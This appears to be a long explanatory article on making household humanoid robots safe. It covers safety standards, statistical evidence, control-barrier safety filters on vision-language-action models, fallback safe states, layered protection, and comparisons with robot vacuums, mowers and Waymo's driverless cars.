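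The method would transfer fairly well to homes. A maker could list triggers such as glass doors, steam, blankets and babies on tables, and test the robot with each. For those it couldn't handle, the maker would have to change the robot or limit its use, for example by not letting it carry hot liquids when children are at home. But ISO 21448 doesn't apply to home robots, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 doesn't list it as an indispensable standard. The draft does list IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors that protect people. That should help makers use newer kinds of sensor, but judging whether something is dangerous is harder than measuring where it is.

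The document that deals most directly with AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology. They can't fully do so for Class II, but they can find other methods that give enough assurance. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes uses of AI, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI kept separate so that it cannot affect the safety function.

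A small, fixed network that only detects whether a person is in front of the robot might reach Class II. A vision-language model that decides whether a situation is dangerous would probably be in Class III today. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses of its robot planner is consistent with this. The report contains guidance but no binding requirements, so assessors can use its terms to describe a system but not to decide whether it passes. ISO and the IEC have been working on a fuller specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

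Updates create another difficulty because, strictly speaking, evidence about one version of a model doesn't apply to the next. If a company updates its robots every month, a fleet of 1,000 collects only 120,000 hours on each version. With no failures, that is enough to show level a. To show level d within the month, the company would need 25,000 robots, more than three times the number of full-size humanoids sold in 2025. It could reasonably reuse old evidence if the person detector were a separate program that the update didn't touch. But if a single network both perceives and acts, retraining it to fold towels may change how it responds to people. This is a practical concern, since Nvidia's newer GR00T model was less safe than its predecessor on the same tabletop tasks.

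New homes weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a robot always fails in kitchens with one kind of glass door. Running it for 3,000 hours in each of 1,000 homes gives 3 million hours of testing, but in only 1,000 kitchens. If none of them has that kind of door, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 kitchens do. Among a million customers, the robot could still fail in about 3,000 homes. Testing for twice as long in the same homes wouldn't improve this figure.

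Learned perception can still make a robot safer. A robot that detects 99% of the people a scanner would miss is better than one with only the scanner. But learned perception is hard to justify as the sole protection against a serious injury, because no company can yet show that it fails as rarely as a factory would require. The maker's main alternative is to use a smaller program, which engineers can certify, to catch the model's mistakes.

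### Should the standard set limits and tests?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest part of the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on how the robot and people affect each other, rather than being a fixed property of the machine. The robot changes what people do, and people change what the robot perceives and does next. For example, a robot might detect an elderly man and stop soon enough to pass a test of stopping distance, but he could still fall while stepping back from it.

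According to Lee, the standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding pass criteria, test methods or enforcement for dangers that arise between a person and a robot. He doesn't think makers can solve this by restricting where the robot works, because a humanoid that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic one. He also asks whose way of walking should set the baseline, and points out that older people, often the intended users, have little say in the working groups.

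The point about enforcement is partly misdirected, since governments and courts enforce rules and ISO cannot. The complaint about tests also needs qualification, because the 2024 draft has a clause on verification and validation for autonomous decisions, as it does for most other hazards, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. ISO has also published test methods for the current edition. But the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. Two companies could both claim to follow the standard after testing with very different people, or with none. Lee's criticism therefore looks right about the interaction between robots and people.

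There are good reasons for a standard to set goals and leave the methods open. According to the draft's introduction, risks vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install, program and use it, so the right protective measures vary too. The same standard has to cover an exoskeleton, a hotel delivery robot and a humanoid. A method written around today's laser scanners might also rule out a better sensor. Companies might also train learned robots on the official test, and a robot that had memorised 500 standard scenes would pass without being much safer in a real kitchen. The revision began before home humanoids went on sale, and a bad limit could be worse than none if it gave families false confidence.

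These are good reasons not to prescribe a design, but much weaker reasons not to set a limit or a common test. A committee could require a robot to detect a given share of people in a given range of poses without specifying whether it uses cameras, radar or tags. An independent laboratory could keep the test scenes secret and change them every year so companies couldn't train on them. To address Lee's concern, it would also have to record what the people did, including whether anyone stumbled while getting out of the robot's way. Even a test with a few thousand approaches would fall far short of showing level d, but it would let a family compare two robots, which they can't do from private risk assessments.

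## Can a simple verified layer keep a learned robot safe?

Engineers can't review the billions of numbers in a learned model, but they can check a program of a few hundred lines. Many researchers therefore want to pair the model with a small separate program called a safety filter. The model proposes each action, such as moving the hand forward at half a metre per second, and the filter checks it against a few rules. The filter passes safe actions on unchanged and alters or blocks unsafe ones. The model can then make many kinds of mistakes without hurting anybody, as long as the filter gets a few things right.

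A safety filter works only if every command goes through it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes this part of its definition of a guardrail, which must be "non-bypassable" and sit between the AI's proposals and the robot's physical movements.

The filter also has to be small. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) argues that current tools can't verify a system that mixes safety-critical decisions with a large model's perception and language processing. In its design, FEARL, a large module condenses the camera images and the instruction into a short set of numbers. A small module combines these with simple sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the final action. Engineers then need to verify only the small module.

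### Caps, backup controllers and barrier functions

The simplest filter is a fixed cap on speed or force. If the cap is 0.25 m/s and the model outputs a command of 1 m/s, the robot moves at 0.25 m/s. A cap doesn't need a camera, so it still works when the robot fails to detect somebody. But it has to be set for the worst case, so the robot is just as slow in an empty room as in a crowded one.

A second approach is to keep a trusted backup controller ready. The learned model drives the robot while a monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state after the model's next action. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling towards a staircase at 0.8 m/s, its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks 20 times a second. Braking takes 16 cm, and the robot covers 4 cm between checks. The monitor can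 therefore leave the model in control until the robot is 20 cm from the top step. This works even if the model hasn't learned to avoid stairs, but the monitor needs accurate information about where the stairs are and how well the brakes work on that floor.

A handover like this can be abrupt. A control barrier function instead tightens the limit gradually as the robot gets closer to danger. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and require that

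$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin, $h$. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but the allowed rate approaches zero as $h$ does. If the condition always holds, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h(0)$ is the starting margin, so $h$ never reaches zero.

### A robot, a person and a wrong distance

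Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.4 metres from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $h = d - 0.4$ m. When the robot approaches at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at the same speed, so the condition becomes

$$v \leq \alpha(d - 0.4\text{ m})$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second and the person 1.2 metres away, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s. If the model outputs an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it cuts 1 m/s to 0.8. At 0.7 metres the limit is 0.3 m/s, and at 0.4 metres the robot may not come any closer, although it can still move sideways or back.

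$\alpha$ has to match how hard the robot can brake. With $\alpha$ = 10 per second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s doesn't have to slow down until it is 5 cm from the boundary, where it must brake at 5 m/s². A light arm may be able to brake that hard, but a humanoid carrying a laundry basket probably can't.

The robot's speed limit also depends on the person's movement. If they walk towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, its limit at 1.2 metres drops from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s. If they walk at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s, which it can't do if there's a cupboard behind it. The filter can guarantee only that the robot doesn't close the gap, so a running toddler can still collide with it.

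All of this assumes that the robot measures $d$ accurately. Suppose the person is 0.7 metres away but the cameras measure the distance as 1.2 metres. The filter then allows 0.8 m/s, although the safe limit is 0.3 m/s. If the error stays the same, the robot crosses the 0.4-metre boundary after about half a second and touches the person after about two seconds, even though the filter's equation holds the whole time. The robot is moving at only 0.1 m/s by then, so the contact may be harmless, but an error of one metre would allow contact at 0.6 m/s.

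An engineer can allow for a known error by adding it to the margin. If distances may be wrong by half a metre, the robot has to stay 0.9 metres from the person's estimated position, which takes up most of a kitchen aisle. No margin helps if the robot hasn't detected the person, because the calculation then has no $d$ and the only limit is the fixed cap.

In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher calls for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Separating the safety check from the model's decisions is a good idea, but the zone still depends on the AI being right if the robot uses a learned detector to find people. If the detector gets a person's location wrong, the zone will be in the wrong place.

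### Tests on vision-language-action models

Several groups have added barrier functions to VLAs. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Other software locates the carton with depth cameras and draws an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. The filter then finds the smallest change to the VLA's proposed movement that satisfies the barrier condition for the two shapes.

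The group tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenarios with household objects placed in the robot's way. The filter raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 avoided all collisions from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, because the robot no longer knocked things over in front of the object it needed.

However, Hu and colleagues' proof that the gripper won't collide assumes that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. The arm's elbow could also hit things, since the filter protected only the gripper. The proven calculation took about a third of a millisecond per step and seems to have worked, but the learned software that supplied its inputs had no such proof.

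AEGIS also lowered success on the longest tasks, from 54% to 46%. When the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, it can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high above the table. This distribution shift may make the VLA behave erratically.

Moving obstacles are harder for filters of this kind, which typically identify obstacles only once, at the start of a task, because doing so with a large model is slow. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles that slide into the robot's way. A filter that located the obstacle only at the start barely helped. The robot collided in 71% of attempts on average, compared with 76% without any filter.

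Their own filter, KNOWS, updates 20 times a second. It reads a small part of the VLA's internal activity that shows which object the robot is reaching for, and treats every other object as an obstacle. Collisions fell to 27%, and the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision rose from 21% to 56%. But overall success was no higher than without a filter, and in two of the four groups of tasks it fell by 18 to 20 percentage points.

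The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, which matters if the robot is carrying a long knife or a pan. The researchers also ran the filter on a real arm while people interfered with the arm's work. The table compares the three filters, all tested with π0.5 in simulation. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

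| Filter | Attempts without a collision: no filter | With filter | Task success: no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 17% | 69% | 58% | 68% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | 24% | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| VLPSA | 23% | 91% | Not given | Higher than without |

These are large improvements from programs that need no retraining of the VLA. But even the best filter left a collision in about one attempt in eleven, far more than a factory would accept. The tests deliberately put obstacles in the way, so a robot in a tidy kitchen would collide less often. But the simulated obstacles were objects such as milk cartons, which are easier to enclose in an ellipsoid than a crawling baby is.

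*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows how much perception matters by comparing filters that received the obstacles' true positions from the simulator with filters that had to work from camera images. The robot completed more tasks when the filter had the true positions, with a similar or lower collision rate. With camera images, collisions remained frequent when the robot had to grab an object or wipe a surface.

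### Hazards without a distance

Barrier functions suit collisions because a program can calculate the distance between a robot and what it might hit. Many household dangers can't be measured this way. A robot can satisfy every barrier condition, staying at least 0.4 metres from a baby and touching nothing on the table, and still put a bottle of medicine beside the baby, within reach. This was the mistake that the best models made most often in earlier tests.

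Engineers can sometimes translate a semantic hazard into geometry. If the robot is carrying hot oil, the margin could grow from 0.4 metres to 1 metre, which would cut the permitted speed at 1.2 metres from 0.8 to 0.2 m/s. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' experiments of this kind. One filter restricted a real robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge, and kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In another study, with a four-legged robot, the failures that remained after 30 trials all came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. The filter is as reliable as before, but it depends on the model to recognise that the oil is hot.

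Some hazards involve a chain of events. In Tsai and colleagues' main example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A filter that measures only the gap between arm and pitcher would allow every step.

The paper proposes a goal it calls open-world safety, which means that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't finish the job. This requires that the rules the robot is following still fit the situation and that the robot still have a way to obey them. A robot that overlooks the cord fails the first condition, and one that notices a child too late to stop fails the second.

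To keep the rules up to date, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to store them separately from its current task, along with a record of who may change them. A guest could ask for a drink but couldn't lift the owner's ban on entering the nursery. If the robot can't tell whether a lamp's cord is caught, it should look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp. It also needs to remember unfinished tasks. If someone interrupts it while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, it shouldn't wipe a pale chair with that cloth an hour later just because the cloth is marked "cleaned" on its task list. The paper suggests testing the protection by searching simulations for conditions in which it fails, then recreating them in a physical arena with a yearly competition.

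The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet how well this would work. A learned model would still have to detect a hazardous cord. The proposal would mainly help when the robot detects its own uncertainty, because it would then treat an open question as a possible danger instead of as permission. That should prevent some accidents, but the robot would be slower and ask more questions. A verified program could enforce some other parts of the proposal. For example, checking who may unlock the nursery is ordinary access control, which doesn't need a neural network.

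### When stopping is the wrong response

Most filters need a fallback for when no proposed action is safe, and the usual choice is to stop. KNOWS, for example, sets the arm's movement to zero. A Chinese standard for humanoids similarly requires a robot that loses its control connection or meets an unfamiliar situation to go into a safe state, such as freezing or slowly lowering its arms, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). These responses are sensible when the robot's hands are empty, but much less so in the middle of some household jobs.

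| What the robot is doing | What can happen if it freezes | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a frail person out of a chair | The person loses their balance halfway up | Keep supporting them and lower them back into the chair |
| Frying food | The pan stays on the heat and the oil catches fire | Turn off the burner, then move away |
| Carrying a pan of hot oil | The oil slops over, or a child pulls on the arm | Slow down gently and put the pan at the back of the worktop |

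Even an ordinary stop depends on the load. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, which tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. A walking adult covers 22 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the robot has to start braking earlier when it is carrying something hot. The filter therefore needs information about what is in the pan.

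Better safe states also make the verified layer harder to verify. A program that cuts the robot's speed to zero is short, but one that turns off a burner has to find the knob, turn it the right way and check that the flame is out. That takes perception and dexterity, the skills engineers couldn't verify in the first place. A maker could avoid the problem by barring the robot from any job without a simple safe state, or by moving part of the job to the appliance. A hob that switches itself off when it stops receiving a signal from the robot would need only a receiver and a timer.

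Agility Robotics makes the warehouse humanoid Digit. Its *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety controller that was separate from the robot. When communication with the controller failed, the robot fell over, so the safety system created a new hazard. The company then put a safety controller on board, a small industrial computer that steps in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop that works even if the robot loses its connection. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

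Agility's newest model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. The company unveiled it in September 2026 and will ship it in 2027. When the robot detects somebody nearby, it can keep away, stop or sit down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, says the response depends on "what sort of human presence is detected", as quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026).

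Kneeling is a good safe state for a humanoid because a kneeling robot is much less likely to fall than a standing one, and it falls a shorter distance if it does. For a humanoid of average weight, lowering the centre of mass from 0.85 to 0.4 metres cuts the energy of a fall from 550 to about 260 joules, which is still far more than a person can safely absorb.

Kneeling would work less well in a kitchen. It takes time and floor space, and if the robot were holding a pan of oil, kneeling would bring the oil down to a toddler's height. A robot that knelt whenever someone came in would also get little done. Agility doesn't claim to have solved these problems. Its stated goal is to work near people "at a safe distance", and it expects that homes will require far more advanced technology and stronger evidence.

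The kneeling response also depends on learned perception, since Digit 5 uses AI to detect people. If the AI misses someone, the robot stays standing and keeps working. Agility Robotics says companies should measure how well such AI performs and keep checking it after delivery, but its account gives no figures for Digit.

### Two layers and one camera

No single layer is good enough, so engineers stack them. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* recommends checkpoints at several stages of a robot's software so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. The arithmetic looks very favourable. If a learned model overlooks one person in 100, and a filter also overlooks one in 100, the two together overlook only one in 10,000:

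$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

This is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss a person the model has missed. If both use the same camera and steam covers the lens, they miss the same person. If all their failures coincide, the rate is still one in 100, the same as with one layer.

The usual case is somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each layer's misses come from causes that affect both, such as steam or darkness, and the rest are independent. The combined rate is then

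$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

or about one in 900, eleven times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. A third layer using the same camera would bring the rate down only to one in 1,000, however good its software was.

Layers can share sources of error other than a camera. Tsai and colleagues point out that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed and still fail together because they rely on the same out-of-date information about the room. KNOWS has a less obvious dependence, because its filter exempts from the barrier whichever object the VLA identifies as the target. This makes it fast, but if the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the filter exempts that object too.

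Giving a filter its own sensors removes some of these shared causes. FEARL's small module has its own sensors, although the design is mainly meant to make verification possible. A laser scanner works in a dark room where a camera doesn't, but both can miss a glass door. Force sensors in the joints are even more independent because they detect contact, so steam, glass and darkness don't affect them. They can stop an arm that has hit someone after every camera-based layer failed to prevent it. But they act only after contact begins, so they are of little use unless the arm is slow and light.

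A safety layer can also be outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has brought in FORT Robotics to add an external safety system. It includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. A supervisor with a pendant is about as independent of the robot's cameras as a safety layer can be, but can only protect people while watching the robot.

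To test whether the layers fail independently, a maker would have to run them all together in the conditions most likely to defeat several at once, such as steam, darkness, or a child under a blanket, and count how often they all miss. Showing a joint miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials without a single joint miss. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 for each layer separately takes only about 300 trials per layer, so makers will be tempted to do that and multiply the rates, which assumes the layers fail independently.

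## What do robot vacuums, robot mowers and driverless cars show about scaling?

No general-purpose robot has been used in enough homes to show whether its safety measures would work for thousands of families. But robot vacuums, robot mowers and driverless cars already operate in large numbers outside controlled sites, around people with no training. A vacuum is safe mainly because its body is weak, and a mower mainly because of the guard around its blades. A driverless car relies on good perception in places its operator has chosen and checked.

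### Vacuums and their weak bodies

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. These robots need almost no judgement to be safe. One that weighs 3.5 kg and moves at 0.3 m/s has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, less than a third of the limit for a brief impact to the hand. The front bumper is a switch that makes the robot stop and turn when it touches something.

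Cliff sensors keep a robot vacuum from falling down the stairs. They shine infrared light at the floor, and if too little comes back, the robot treats the spot as a drop and backs away. If the light burns out, the robot also detects a drop, so it stops. By contrast, a robot that relies on a radio tag to detect a child could keep moving if the tag's battery died. Cliff sensors sometimes mistake a black rug for a drop, but the only harm is that the rug doesn't get cleaned.

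Owners can also set no-go zones, mostly to protect cables, pet bowls and delicate rugs. If an owner forgets one, the robot usually makes a mess, so the family's safety doesn't depend on anyone keeping the map up to date.

Even a weak robot can hurt someone in an unusual position. In 2015 a robot vacuum caught the hair of a South Korean woman who was napping on the floor, according to The Robot Report. Firefighters freed her, and she lost a few strands of hair.

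It is hard to say how often such incidents happen. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, but its *NEISS Data Highlights* reports them by broad product group. LendingTree, a loan-comparison site, counts 188,704 vacuum-cleaner injuries over ten years but doesn't separate robots from ordinary vacuums. Recalls can involve hazards unrelated to movement, such as the April 2026 recall of about 5,000 robotic pool vacuums because their batteries could overheat (CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards*).

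The safety record of robot vacuums is good evidence for limiting a robot's physical strength, but a humanoid that weak couldn't lift a laundry basket.

### Mowers and their blades

A robot mower is slow too, but it carries spinning blades. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), the safety standard for these machines, covers how quickly the blades must stop and the sensors that detect when the mower tilts, hits something or leaves the ground. Its tests use a finger-shaped probe and models of a standing child's foot and a kneeling child's foot. A mower can pass without recognising a child, as long as its blades don't reach the probes. According to CPSC's *Mowers*, this standard is voluntary in the United States, while walk-behind mowers are subject to a federal safety rule.

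The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest has repeatedly tested robot mowers with dummy limbs. In 2018 all eight mowers detected a standing child, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling child (The Star, 2018). In 2022 none damaged the child dummy's foot, but almost all cut its arm, a wooden stick 4 cm thick (Jungfer, 2022, *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*). The one mower that did not cut the arm got only a "satisfactory" for mowing. In 2024 seven of eight mowers met the European standard for children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest marked all eight down under its own stricter criteria (Jungfer, 2024, *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*).

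The models changed from year to year, so these results don't show a clean trend, but they suggest that makers protect the body parts that the official test covers. A standard for home humanoids could have the same weakness if it tested for standing adults but not babies under blankets.

Injury statistics for mowers have the same gap as those for vacuums. Almost 4,800 American children a year receive emergency treatment for mower injuries, according to Medical Xpress' *Lawn mower injuries send 13 children to the emergency department every day* (2017). The underlying study, *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* (2017), covers all mowers in a period when few American gardens had a robotic one. Robot mowers might reduce the total by replacing more dangerous machines, but these figures don't show whether they do.

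The most informative tests of a mower's perception involve hedgehogs, which are small, active at night, and curl up when threatened instead of running away. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a Green party motion in the German parliament, describes a Danish test from 2021 that used dead hedgehogs and dummies. None of the 18 mowers reliably detected the animals before touching them. According to Jungfer, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen found that young hedgehogs often suffered serious or fatal injuries, while the largest were often too big for the blades to reach. Her study provided no evidence that cameras meant to spot hedgehogs worked.

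Perception has since improved. In a German test in 2025, five models still failed to avoid hedgehogs reliably. But according to Ebner and colleagues, more recent tests show substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with lasers. The motion also cites a count of 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, 47% of which died. This count is less reliable than the controlled tests because the motion's purpose is to tighten the rules, and because it's often hard to tell afterwards which machine injured an animal.

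Several German cities, including Cologne and Munich, have banned robot mowers at night. Cities can't check every garden, so under the motion, makers would block night-time operation in software, with free updates for many mowers already in use. This would still constrain the environment, since it keeps mowers and hedgehogs apart, but it would cost very little per garden and owners wouldn't have to remember the ban.

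Makers are also replacing the boundary wire with cameras, lasers and satellite navigation. The wire works, but owners have to lay it around the lawn, which is a nuisance. In the 2024 test, two camera-guided mowers had trouble with narrow borders, and one kept heading for the neighbour's lawn until a fence stopped it. *Robot mower tested* (selbst ist der Mann, 2025) covers eight wire-free mowers, one of which failed on safety. Mower makers are therefore shifting towards the agent strategy for navigation, while still relying on guards and contact sensors to protect people from the blades.

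### How Waymo chooses and maps its streets

Driverless cars are the best evidence that learned perception can protect people from a heavy, fast machine. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The cities haven't rebuilt their streets for these taxis, and pedestrians don't wear tags to help the taxis detect them.

Waymo instead restricts its own cars. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California regulators, sets out when and where they may drive. They may use all types of road, day and night, in rain and fog, but they must stay inside a defined area and may not drive themselves when snow or ice is widespread on the roads. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, and a car that ends up outside them should bring itself to a safe state. The company considers its technology "highly transferable",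 but still validates the cars in each new area before removing the driver.

Waymo also maps each area before offering rides there. Employees drive down each street in cars with laser scanners, which build a 3D picture of it (Waymo, 2020). The finished map includes speed limits, lane lines, traffic lights and stop signs, so before a car detects a driver on a side street, it already has a record that the driver must stop. If a car finds that a street has changed, it alerts the rest of the fleet. Mapping also reveals unusual local features, such as the hundreds of shop mannequins in Los Angeles' Fashion District that a car could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. Mapping takes time. Waymo planned to begin mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

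### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the differences and percentages in that comparison.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
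|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US regulators require and count every crash, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same basic method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

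Waymo did the analysis itself but publishes the data so that others can check it. The most debatable step is a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figures aren't corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The comparison covers only surface streets, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and includes drunk and distracted drivers in the human group. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths. But these limitations are very unlikely to account for a reduction this large.

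Driverless cars still have human help. Brooks describes remote staff who can give a car instructions when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers who come to close doors that passengers left open. He also reports that Waymo pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Quartz (2026) notes that some cars have driven onto flooded roads.

### Where a home differs from a street

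Waymo's record shows that machines can learn to avoid people, but the comparison with homes fails in several ways. Governments have spent more than a century making streets predictable, with lanes, crossings, traffic lights and driving tests. Waymo didn't have to pay for this, and its cars can assume that most people will follow the rules, whereas a home robot has no right-of-way rules to rely on.

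A car also never has to touch a pedestrian, so any contact is a failure, and slowing down or stopping is usually a good response when the system is uncertain. A home robot that helps somebody out of a chair has to touch them, and stopping halfway could make them fall.

Waymo looks after its own fleet, which had about 4,000 cars in May 2026, according to Quartz. Employees can clean a dirty sensor, and the company can keep every car off the road when a storm is coming. A family, by contrast, might not notice that steam has left a film of grease on their robot's camera.

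The maps that driverless cars use are also harder to reproduce in homes. Thousands of passengers share the cost of mapping one street, but a map of a kitchen is useful to only one household. A home robot can make its own map, as vacuums do, but nobody from the company comes to check it, and it can be out of date the next day if the family moves the table.

Operators of driverless cars must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Makers of home robots have no equivalent duty in the United States. Even if they did, we would have no good human benchmark for comparison, because nobody records how many hours people spend on risky household tasks, such as carrying hot pans near toddlers.

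Home robots would also build up experience more slowly than driverless cars. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 18 million hours. A thousand home robots working four hours a day would need more than 12 years to match that.

### How the costs grow

Fitting out a second home costs about as much as fitting out the first. Improving a model is expensive, but the maker pays for it once and can then copy the improved model to every robot. The maker still has to show that the model is safe in each new kind of setting, as Waymo does in each new area.

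Let $a$ be the cost of fitting out one home, including upkeep over the robot's life, and $b$ the cost per home of relying on the model, for such things as better sensors and remote support. Improving the model costs $F$, and proving it safe costs $V$ in each of $s$ settings. A setting here is a group of homes similar enough for evidence from some to apply to the others. The two strategies cost the same when the number of homes is

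$$N = \frac{F + sV}{a - b}$$

Suppose a fit-out costs \$2,500 and its upkeep \$300 a year for five years, so $a$ is \$4,000. Suppose also that $b$ is \$1,000, $F$ is \$1 billion, and the maker has to spend \$20 million to prove the model safe in each of 50 settings. The shared costs are then \$2 billion, and the break-even point is about 670,000 homes. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how much the break-even point depends on them.

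| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 670,000 homes |
| The maker needs most of the model for chores anyway, so safety adds only \$200 million | 400,000 homes |
| Every home needs its own \$1,000 safety check | 1 million homes |
| Homes vary more, so there are 200 settings | 1.7 million homes |
| Updates force the maker to repeat the proof every year for five years | 2 million homes |
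| A simpler fit-out costs \$1,500, including upkeep | 4 million homes |
| A fit-out costs \$1,000 or less | Never |

Spread over 10,000 homes, the shared costs in the original example would be \$200,000 per home, far too much for a \$20,000 robot. Fitting out 55 million homes would cost \$220 billion, compared with \$57 billion for the model. Only 82,000 humanoids are projected to ship in 2026, mostly to workplaces, so in this example constraining the environment would be much cheaper today.

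For the cheapest constraints, improving the robot never becomes the less expensive option. An interlock on an existing stair gate might cost less than the extra sensors the model needs, and a software rule that bars the robot from the stove while children are awake costs almost nothing per home. Makers should use such measures however good their models become.

The calculation leaves out who pays. The family would probably pay for the fit-out and the company for the model. A \$2,500 installation would put buyers off, so a company might prefer the model even when the total cost is higher. The calculation also assumes that both strategies make the robot equally safe, which nobody has shown.

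### Warehouse first or home first?

Makers disagree about how to develop robots that are safe in homes. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* argues for a staged route. The company's humanoids first do simple jobs, such as moving plastic totes, inside work cells, where a robot can fall over without hurting anyone. The next stage is a robot that can work outside the cell. Robots would then move into more industries and eventually into homes, probably as lighter and smaller models.

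Agility expects each stage to provide data and income for the next, and larger production runs to bring the price down to no more than that of a family car. Before robots enter homes, it wants outside experts to validate the risk of injury statistically and international standards to be in place. It doesn't consider a robot that works 95% of the time good enough. The company's argument may be right even though this route suits its business of selling warehouse robots.

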